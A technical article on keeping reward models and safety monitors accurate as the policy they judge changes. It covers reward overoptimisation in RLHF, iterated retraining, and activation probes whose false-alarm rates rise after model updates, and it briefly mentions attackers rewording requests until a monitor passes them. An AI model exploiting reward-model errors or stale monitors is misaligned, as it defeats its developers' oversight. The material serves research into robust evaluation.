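# Keeping reward models and safety monitors accurate as a policy's behaviour changes

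## Why an evaluator falls behind the policy it judges

Developers of AI systems use other models, usually smaller ones, to judge what those systems do. Some produce scores that guide training. Others monitor a finished product and raise an alarm when a user seems to want help with something harmful. Developers train both kinds on examples of the system's behaviour from one period. Because the system keeps changing afterwards, a judging model that was accurate at first can become inaccurate within months, even if nobody has changed it.

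The system being judged is the *policy*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions. A chat assistant that answers a question about a late parcel is a policy, and so is the controller of a robot arm. A *reward model* is a learned model that scores the policy's outputs, and developers train the policy to raise those scores. For the parcel question, a reward model might give 2.1 to a reply with the tracking details and 0.4 to one that only apologises.

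*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to fit a reward model. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to reduce a loss of ln(1 + e^(−d)) per pair, where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. If people prefer the tracking details to the apology, d is 1.7 and the loss is 0.17; if they prefer the apology, d is −1.7 and the loss is 1.87. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The pairs also give no direct evidence about kinds of answer they don't include, and many reward models do get worse when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers shifts.

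A *monitor* is a model or rule that flags problems in the policy's inputs, outputs or internal states. A very simple example is a filter that blocks any message from a bank's chat assistant containing a full card number. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads the policy's activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind the probes that look for cyber misuse in the company's Gemini models. The probe takes activations from a middle layer as the model processes a prompt, turns them into a score, and triggers a countermeasure if the score exceeds a threshold. Gemini computes those activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost, whereas checking every conversation with a second language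 model of similar size could double it.

*Evaluator* here means a reward model or a monitor. *Drift* is change over time in the evaluator's inputs. An evaluator is *stale* when it has become less accurate because the policy has changed since the developer fitted the evaluator.

### Where drift comes from

The evaluator itself can cause the drift. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train chat assistants on people's preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the developer first samples pairs of answers from the starting policy and fits the reward model to people's choices between them. Training then moves the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that it scores too highly. The reward model therefore has to score answers from a policy that differs from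 the one it learned from. A policy that changes partly because of its evaluator is a *reactive policy*.

This problem also arises outside AI training. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank acts on its predictions and so changes the outcomes, which the model then no longer matches. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the data distribution as D(θ), where θ is the parameters of the model in use, and describes a loop in which each optimisation of the model shifts the data. With a reward model, this loop can repeat at every training step. If it continues long enough, it leads to overoptimisation, in which the true reward first rises and then falls, as *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes.

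Developers usually limit reactive drift with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each answer drawn from the trained policy, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If a chat assistant opened half its replies with an apology before training and nine in ten afterwards, the divergence, counting only the opening, would be 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Developers subtract a multiple of this number from the reward during training. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the penalty keeps the policy's answers within the range covered by the reward model's training, and away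 from gibberish that happens to score well. But the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, so the policy can still find answers that the reward model overrates while staying close to the starting policy.

A policy can also change for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. Companies compress a model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for a customer, or replace it with a new version, and leave the old probe in place. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this by fitting linear probes to two open-weight models and then changing the models. Fine-tuning often made the probes stale, but compression alone rarely did. Fitting new probes to the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy. The updated models had usually kept the distinction the old probe relied on, but represented it along a different direction from the one the probe reads.

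How bad such an update looks depends on the measure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The deployer's results depend on the *operating point*, which is the share of benign inputs and the share of harmful inputs that set off the alarm at the threshold in use. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but benign prompts start crossing the threshold.

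Real updates come close to this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign prompts and then swapped in updated models. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison with this kind of failure, so a team that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

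Finally, the policy's users and surroundings can change while its weights stay fixed. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists such changes after release: people send different prompts, the mix of users shifts, the document collections that the model searches grow, and some users start probing for weaknesses. A change in prompt length alone can be enough to make an evaluator fail. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted to short prompts failed on very long ones, and they had to design new kinds of probe to handle them.

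These categories can overlap. When an attacker rewrites a request until the monitor lets it through, the change comes from users but is also a reaction to the evaluator, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* classifies adversarial attacks as reactive. The distinction still matters because it affects how long a refit stays accurate. A probe refitted after a software update should hold until the next update. A refitted reward model gives the policy a new target, so the drift resumes in a new direction.

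### Responsiveness against noise

Whatever the source of the drift, someone has to decide how far each new observation should move the evaluator. The simplest case to work by hand is a running average. Let m be the current estimate of some quantity, say the average score that a probe gives to benign prompts, and let x be the score of the latest benign prompt. The update is

m ← m + η(x − m)

where η, the step size, lies between 0 and 1. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, interprets η as the fraction of the latest error that one believes to be a real change in level rather than a one-off. At η = 1 the estimate is simply the last observation. Near 0 it hardly moves.

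If the true value rises by v at every step, and each observation equals the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation σ, the tracking error has two parts.

The estimate lags because the true value keeps moving. Let e be the average gap between them just after an update. If the true value moves by an average of v before the next update, the gap grows to e + v. The update closes a fraction η of that gap, leaving (1 − η)(e + v). In the steady state this equals e, so e = v(1 − η)/η, which is about v/η for small η.

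Noise in the observations adds variance s² to the estimate. Each update multiplies the old estimate by (1 − η) and adds η times a new observation, whose independent noise has variance σ², so the new variance is (1 − η)²s² + η²σ². At steady state this equals s², which gives s² = ησ²/(2 − η), or about ησ²/2 for small η. The Montana State University course notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derive the same expression by summing the squared weights on all past observations and multiplying by σ².

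The mean squared error is the squared lag plus the noise variance, approximately v²/η² + ησ²/2. Its derivative with respect to η is −2v²/η³ + σ²/2, which is zero at

η = (4v²/σ²)^(1/3)

Suppose v = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, meaning that the average benign score rises by 0.001 per prompt and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The best η is then the cube root of 0.0004, about 0.074. The last column of the table converts the errors into false-alarm rates. It assumes that benign scores are normally distributed and that the threshold is 2.33σ above the running average, which would give 1% false alarms if the running average were exactly right.

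| η | Lag | Noise (standard deviation) | Combined error | False-alarm rate, meant to be 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.007 | 0.099 | 9.3% |
| 0.074 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 2.3% |

The slow setting is misleading because its smooth estimate would look like the most trustworthy of the three on a dashboard, but it lags the true value by a full σ. Setting η too low also does more harm than setting it too high, since the combined error grows like 1/η when η is far too small and only like √η when it is too large. Tuning η does not remove the problem. If the drift becomes eight times faster, the best η quadruples and the smallest achievable error still doubles.

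Jensen (2004), in *Forecasting Theory*, gives the same advice to people forecasting sales and stock, explaining that a small weight lags behind trends, a large one passes the noise through, and practice needs something in between. The trade-off matters for evaluators because it also applies to models fitted by gradient steps. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the squared tracking error of such a model by a noise term proportional to η and a drift term proportional to 1/η². Minimising their bound, with the curvature of the loss set to 1, gives a best step of (2v²/σ²)^(1/3). With the numbers above, that is 0.058 instead of 0.074, because their bound holds only up to a constant factor. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) derives the same two opposing terms for a related class of problems. Cutler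 and colleagues assume a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Unlike a regularised linear probe, a large reward model doesn't fit that assumption, so for reward models the formula is little more than a guide to whether the step size should go up or down.

Steady drift also describes changing users better than it describes software updates, which arrive all at once. After a sudden jump, the running average closes half the gap in 69 observations at η = 0.01, 9 at η = 0.074 and 1 at η = 0.5. Cutler and colleagues show that a learner starting far from its target does best when it begins with large steps and shrinks them toward the best constant step size. This suggests temporarily raising η after a known model change, if fresh data are available.

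### What the running average leaves out

The derivation treats v as a fixed number that changes to m do not affect. A reactive policy breaks that assumption. Cutler and colleagues extend their bounds to data that respond to the learner, but the extension requires the response to be smooth and limited. The learner then tracks an equilibrium, a point at which the model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A policy in training probably does not meet these conditions, because optimisation concentrates its outputs where the score is high, which includes the places where the score is most wrong. Even at equilibrium, the reward model could fit the data well while the policy gives poor answers.

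The derivation also assumes that x arrives immediately. If a human reviewer takes d steps to return a label, the average follows the true value from d steps ago, and the lag grows by v × d whatever the step size. In the worked example, a delay of 100 prompts adds 0.1, which is eight times the lag at the best η. A forecaster can add a trend term to correct for this, as Nau does for ordinary time series, if the drift is regular enough to extrapolate. Sometimes no new labels arrive at all, as in Shire and Kim's set-up, where the deployer has only stored prompts from before the update.

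Drift is also harder to track when harms are rare. Nearly every prompt updates the average score for benign prompts, but the average for harmful prompts can change only when somebody finds and labels one. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, 10,000 prompts' worth of drift builds up between observations even if reviewers catch every case, which they probably won't. If they review only what the monitor flagged, the harmful prompts it has started to miss never enter the average. After an update, a deployer can use stored benign prompts to measure the new false-alarm rate within minutes, but measuring the detection rate requires labelled harmful examples, and old ones may no longer resemble what attackers send.

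## A reward model left unchanged while the policy trains against it

A developer who does nothing about drift fits the reward model once, freezes it and trains the policy against it. The score rises throughout, so the training curve looks healthy. To track true quality, people would have to judge the policy's outputs repeatedly during training, and few teams can afford that many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using another model in place of the people.

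This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the true reward. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and then optimised policies against the smaller models. Since the gold model can easily score any answer, they could track the true reward throughout. The design ignores any gap between the gold model's scores and people's actual preferences, so it probably understates the problem.

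They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved as d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. The gold reward rose and then fell, and two formulas fitted it well:

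best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The gain peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at βd when d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. The reinforcement learning derivative becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails there.

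With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. With the same constants, the gain from reinforcement learning would peak at about d = 8,100, so the last column of the table uses β = 0.383 to make it peak at d = 5 too.

| d | KL | Best-of-n gain (β = 0.1) | Reinforcement-learning gain (β = 0.383) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.88 | 1.62 |
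| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 1.92 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 1.18 |
| 13.6 | 185 | −4.90 | 0 |

These are round numbers for illustration. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would require choosing among about 200 billion answers, whereas Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. They chose the best-of-n formula using only results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at 60,000. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

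The reinforcement-learning curve also appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the preference pairs themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula relates d to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. So a fixed set of preferences seems to be enough to cause overoptimisation.

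### What moves the peak

In reinforcement learning, a larger reward model lowers β and leaves α almost unchanged. Because β appears in an exponent, a small reduction can move the peak a lot. In the example, lowering β from 0.383 to 0.30 moves the peak from d = 5 to about 10. The policy's size hardly affects where the peak falls, and policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

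More preference data also helps, but Gao and colleagues found no clear scaling law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL at which to stop should grow as log M, so doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7 units.

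The experiments strongly support slow growth but offer less support for the exact formula. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Results from the two larger reward models did favour √(log M). All of these experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one by reinforcement learning, so the numbers may not apply to a policy that is being trained.

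Their theory also can't produce a decline in average true reward, although optimisation can stop raising it. In the proof, each answer's score is its average true reward given all the comparisons, so the expected true reward equals the expected score under any policy. Gao and colleagues reach a similar result for noise. If the score equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score still raises the gold reward, but by less than the score rises. When the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the gold reward rises by half a point on average for each point of score gained.

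A falling gold reward therefore suggests a worse problem than noise, which is that the reward model gives high scores to answers its training data barely cover. Gao and colleagues suspect that the policy's outputs move outside the range the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better within that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

### Why more data from the old policy doesn't fix it

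*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that a reward model is usually too simple to match people's preferences on all answers, so its best fit is a compromise that depends on which answers are common in the data.

Suppose a reward model can score summaries only by length, adding b points for every 20 words. People consider 40 words ideal and rate 40-word summaries one point above those of 20 or 60 words. They pick the 40-word summary over either alternative 73% of the time, as the standard preference model predicts for a one-point difference. They have no preference between a 20-word summary and a 60-word one.

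The starting policy writes 20-word summaries 45% of the time, 40-word summaries 45% of the time and 60-word summaries 10% of the time. Most of the informative pairs therefore compare a 20-word summary with a 40-word one, and the value of b that minimises the average loss is +0.35. Training against that score makes the summaries longer, until the shares are 10%, 45% and 45%. Most of the informative pairs from this new policy would compare 40 words with 60, and the best b for them is −0.35. The frozen reward model's b now has the wrong sign. Another million pairs from the starting policy would only make the estimate of +0.35 more precise.

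Statisticians call this covariate shift under a misspecified model. Covariate shift means that the inputs have changed but people's opinion of any given pair hasn't. The model is misspecified because it can't score each length separately. If it could, the same scores would be best for every policy that writes all three lengths, and with enough data the drift would do no harm. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* shows that when the reward model is misspecified, as is realistic, the usual procedure can miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data and training.

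### Reweighting the old comparisons

The obvious remedy is to collect fresh preferences on the current policy's answers, which costs time and money. The alternative in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* is importance weighting, which makes old comparisons count more or less according to how likely the current policy would be to produce them. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [π_now(y₁) / π_start(y₁)] × [π_now(y₂) / π_start(y₂)]

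where π is the probability that each policy gives the answer. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other half as likely, the pair counts 1.5 times.

In the length example, 1,000 pairs from the starting policy include about 405 that compare a 20-word summary with a 40-word one, 90 that compare 40 words with 60, and 90 that compare 20 words with 60. The rest compare summaries of equal length and carry no information about b. The weights are 0.22, 4.5 and 1, so the three groups count as 90, 405 and 90 pairs, which is the mix the current policy would produce. Refitting on the weighted pairs gives b = −0.35 without new labels.

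The full procedure for language models goes as follows:

1. Sample 278,496 pairs of answers from the starting policy, label them and fit the reward model.
2. Train the policy on 100,000 sampled answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.
3. Compute how likely each stored answer is under the current and starting policies, weight the pairs and refit the reward model on the old labels.
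4. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy from now on, reset the parts of the training algorithm that had adapted to the old scores, and train on another 100,000 answers. Then return to step 3.

Moving the penalty's reference point matters because the refitted model is also accurate only locally. In the example, b = −0.35 would push the policy back past 40 words to 20, and the error would start again in the other direction.

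The experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion to summarise Reddit posts and answer short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. The main baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning against the frozen reward model. The others were DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs; WPO, a weighted form of DPO; and RLP-SPG, which refits the reward model on new answers with machine-made labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model preferred to a reference answer.

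| Task and policy | Frozen reward model | Best other baseline | Reward model refitted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 57.1 (RLP-SPG) | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5 | 77.1 (WPO) | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 (DPO) | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 71.5 (WPO) | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 23.6 (RLP-SPG) | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 (DPO) | 69.5 |

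The gains on summaries are large. In a further test with GPT-4.1 nano instead of the gold model as labeller and judge, the correction raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. The chatbot gains of about 3 points are much less convincing, because only the first row averages several runs, and the frozen baseline's standard deviation in that row was 2.7 points. The correction takes little extra compute, as two refits lengthened training from 549 to 653 minutes on eight A100 processors.

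Runs that refitted more often, before the policy had seen 100,000 answers, ended with lower gold scores, perhaps because each reset leaves the training algorithm with poor estimates for a while.

### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Refitting the reward model during training probably helps less than the theory suggests. In a single-run comparison with Pythia 1B, the baseline with a frozen reward model won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, with the original reward model still frozen, raised the win rate to 67.5%. Refitting the reward model once brought it to 68.6%, and refitting it twice brought it to 71.7%. The moved reference point therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, and the remaining 4.2 are not far outside the variation between runs.

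The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the fit, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* caps them at 10 and then raises them to the power 0.001. No weight then exceeds about 1.002, and a pair that has become e^100 times less likely still keeps 90% of its weight. The comparison doesn't include an unweighted refit, so it's hard to tell whether the weights helped or whether fitting a second reward model would have been enough. Raw weights did work in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where the corrected policy came close to the optimum after three rounds while ordinary training stalled.

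Raw weights fail for language because they need too much data. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so if that weight doubles, it can take up to four times as much data to keep the bound the same. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows more directly that an accurate weighted average needs roughly e^KL samples, and that the estimate can be badly wrong with far fewer. An answer typical of the new policy is about e^KL times rarer under the old one, so it takes about that many old samples to find one like it.

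A comparison contains two answers, which doubles the KL. The natural logarithm of the number of stored pairs, 278,496, is 12.5, so by this rule they suffice until the policy's KL reaches about 6.3. At a KL of 10, the fit would need 485 million pairs. The plotted training runs extend to a KL of around 80, where the required number has 70 digits. The rule applies to averages in general, and a reward model may need fewer pairs if what it learned from old answers carries over to new ones. The reduction can't be large enough to close that gap, though, so flattening the weights was close to unavoidable.

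Reweighting also can't make up for kinds of text that are missing from the old data. If the policy starts writing 200-word summaries and no stored pair includes one, there is nothing to weight, even though the formula for w is still defined because a language model gives every possible text some probability. We can only learn what people think of those summaries by collecting new labels.

Reweighting may also have less effect on large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found in experiments that importance weights affect a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades if the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical explanation. Weights determine which errors matter most when a model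 can't avoid them all, but a network that ranks every training pair correctly has no errors to trade off. The argument for reweighting assumes a reward model too simple to fit all the data, which a large network may not be. Stopping after one pass through the data may keep the weights effective.

### Slowing the policy instead

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and rely on the KL penalty, whose weight is λ. The policy with the best balance of score and penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to one. With λ = 0.05, the setting in the Pythia 1B experiments above, an extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by 485 million, so a penalty that seems strict can still leave plenty of room for overoptimisation.

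Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold reward at any given KL, so a stronger penalty stopped the policy at a lower KL. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty is useful only to a developer who knows roughly where gold reward peaks, and finding that point requires true labels.

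The penalty also discourages good answers that are far from the policy's starting behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty slows training, and that the developers of some recent models have dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Dropping it is riskier when a learned model scores the answer.

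Moving the reference point is a compromise that works surprisingly well. If every stage were trained to its optimum, moving the reference once with the same frozen reward model would multiply the starting probabilities by e^(score/λ) twice, which is the same as halving λ. Yet when *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* tested weaker penalties in ordinary training, the gold score improved but stayed below that of the full method. How the policy moves away from its starting point seems to matter, as well as how far it moves.

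When two almost identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, because true quality rarely changes that abruptly. Ackermann and colleagues therefore propose that a sharp peak in the score is a sign of error. They find that moving the reference leads training to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. They then penalise large gradients directly, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks without tying it to its starting point.

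In one of their runs, a small model learned school mathematics from scores given by another language model, which had the correct answers. The true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew, and penalising the gradient prevented the collapse. A sudden rise in the gradient could therefore serve as a warning that needs no new labels. Their proof assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and covers only sharp errors. A reward model that steadily overrates longer summaries has no sharp peak, so the gradient penalty could leave that error in place.

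## Retraining the reward model in rounds

Developers who can afford new labels on the current policy's answers collect them in rounds:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the latest policy.
2. Ask people which answer in each pair they prefer.
3. Refit the reward model to the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
4. Train the policy against the refitted reward model, then return to step 1.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) points out that updating a language model takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore gather a large batch of comparisons in each round, rather than updating the reward model and the policy after every comparison. The reward model usually stays frozen within a round, so the policy can still overoptimise against it before the next refit.

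### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes an early version of the loop. About once a week, Anthropic's researchers trained new reward models and policies, then gave the new policies to the crowdworkers who supplied the comparisons.

Their reason came partly from a test of how far a reward model could be trusted. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. The two models' scores showed similar progress for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model the policy was trained against gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models fitted to the same kind of data will share some errors, and shared errors don't make their scores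 differ.

Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data. An untrained policy rarely writes two excellent answers to the same question, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons between such answers. A policy trained to score highly writes many of these pairs, which people can label to supply the missing comparisons. Each week, Bai and colleagues added the new comparisons to the existing ones and trained new models instead of continuing with the old ones. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they also had the crowdworkers talk to several snapshots of the policy at once, from different rounds and different points in training.

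To check that the benefit didn't just come from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One relied on about 44,000 comparisons from their early models. The other relied on the same total, with about 15,000 each from the early models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

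The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out pairs from the early models, 70% from best-of-n sampling and 67% from the policies trained in rounds. It was trained on all three kinds of answer, so staleness can't explain the decline. Later policies write better answers, and it is harder to choose between two good ones. A team that sees a similar drop on new data therefore can't conclude that its reward model is stale without refitting it and comparing the old and new versions on the same pairs.

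Meta's report on its open-weight chat models, *Llama 2* (2023), supports this reading. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they saw almost no difference. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the policy. Its reason for using fresh data was similar to Anthropic's. It said a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when it hasn't seen answers from the latest policy.

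Meta also found that the policy could lose skills between rounds. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each policy only on the highest-scoring answers from the version before, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming verse. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. As a further check, it scored its policies with a separate reward model trained on public preference data, and found no sign that these scores were diverging from its own reward model's.

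Fresh comparisons can still lack the answers a reward model needs to learn from. When Anthropic's crowdworkers tested the models with harmful requests, they chose the more harmful of the two answers at each turn. This helped them find failures, but it gave the reward model few examples of a model handling such a conversation well. Policies trained early in the project learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More weeks of the same labelling would not have corrected this. Bai and colleagues proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead.

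### How much should several rounds help?

Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning formula to several rounds. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the constants α and β stay the same after each refit. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds add

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds raises the gain by βd log k over a single round covering the same distance. With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.383, a single round peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 1.92. Four rounds over that distance would give a gain of 4.57. Their peak would be at d = 20, where the gain would be 7.7, four times the single-round peak.

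This calculation is optimistic. It implies that every round produces as much gain as the one before, and that a developer could keep gaining by refitting more often. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good near the current policy as the original was near the starting policy, which requires enough fresh labels and enough variety in the policy's answers.

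### Four rounds against a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the effect of several rounds of retraining. The experiments used AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions with simulated human feedback. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million.

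In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice and the gold model chose between the answers. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a reward model, always starting from the same checkpoint, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps they measured the gold score on 2,000 held-out instructions. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to prevent overoptimisation.

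They compared three decisions that the basic loop leaves open.

Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly at KL values between 50 and 200. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons did worse, and a fixed-size sample from all rounds was only slightly better than that. This small difference suggests that old comparisons help mainly by adding data, and less by keeping the reward model accurate on earlier policies. Keeping every comparison requires no extra labels, but fitting the reward model takes more compute each round.

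The policy can train against the latest reward model, against the average or the lowest of the scores from all rounds, or against a single model made by averaging the weights of all the earlier models. With 70-million-parameter reward models, these options gave similar results. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked much better, and by round four performed almost as well as keeping all the comparisons. Both require running every reward model during training, whereas averaging the weights requires running only one.

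Wolf and colleagues started the policy each round from its original version, from the end of the previous round, or from a point between the previous round's start and end, made by averaging the two sets of weights. The choice of starting point produced the worst failures.

| Round | Restart from the original policy | Start partway | Continue the previous policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gold score falls below zero beyond a KL of about 200 | Same | Same |
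| 2 | Improves | Improves | Overoptimises again |
| 3 | Improves | Improves | Average never above zero |
| 4 | Improves slightly, and stays above zero even at high KL | Improves, but stays below the restarted policy | Average never above zero |

Reward scores have no natural zero, so the differences between columns matter more than the scores themselves. The restarted policy gained less in each round, and most methods levelled off after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained in round four in every configuration.

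The continued policy failed even though it had a new reward model each round. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking variety of its answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces, and a policy that has settled on one bad style rarely produces anything else. Comparisons between its answers also become less useful, because both answers in a pair have the same fault. Starting partway helped on average but couldn't rescue the most overoptimised runs. By that point, a refitted reward model may detect the fault, but the policy no longer produces the better answers it would need to recover.

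These failures are compatible with Gao and colleagues' formula, which describes a policy that continues from round to round but stops after a short distance each time. Wolf and colleagues trained for the same number of steps in every round, and the first round was long enough to push the gold score below zero. A developer who wants to continue the same policy from round to round should probably stop each round early, or at least keep a copy from before the score peaked. Restarting the policy each round is safer, and Wolf and colleagues note that Bai and colleagues also did this. However, each round then has to repeat earlier training, and the policy can only go as far as one round takes it.

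Average scores also didn't show the whole problem. Wolf and colleagues rescaled the scores from the reward model and the gold model to the same mean and variance, then measured how much the two distributions differed. The difference shrank as the policy's answers became more like those in the reward model's training data, but it grew again at high KL in every round. This measure can still miss errors, because two reward models can produce the same distribution of scores while giving the high scores to different answers.

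Wolf and colleagues' experiment was small, with Llama 2's reward models trained on about 350 times as many comparisons as it collected in four rounds. It also used labels from a gold model, which are less noisy than human labels. The finding about restarts seems more likely to carry over to large models than the number of useful rounds, because reinforcement learning generally reduces variety, while the point at which gains level off depends on how much data each round adds.

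### When repeated retraining settles

Wolf and colleagues stopped after four rounds, so their results can't show whether the loop would eventually settle. *Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which it settles on a model that another refit would leave unchanged, and calls such a model stable.

The condition depends on three numbers. The loss has strong convexity μ if its slope rises by at least μ per unit change in the model's parameters. It has smoothness L if the slope changes by at most L per unit change in the parameters or the data. The data have sensitivity ε if changing the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured as the average distance probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

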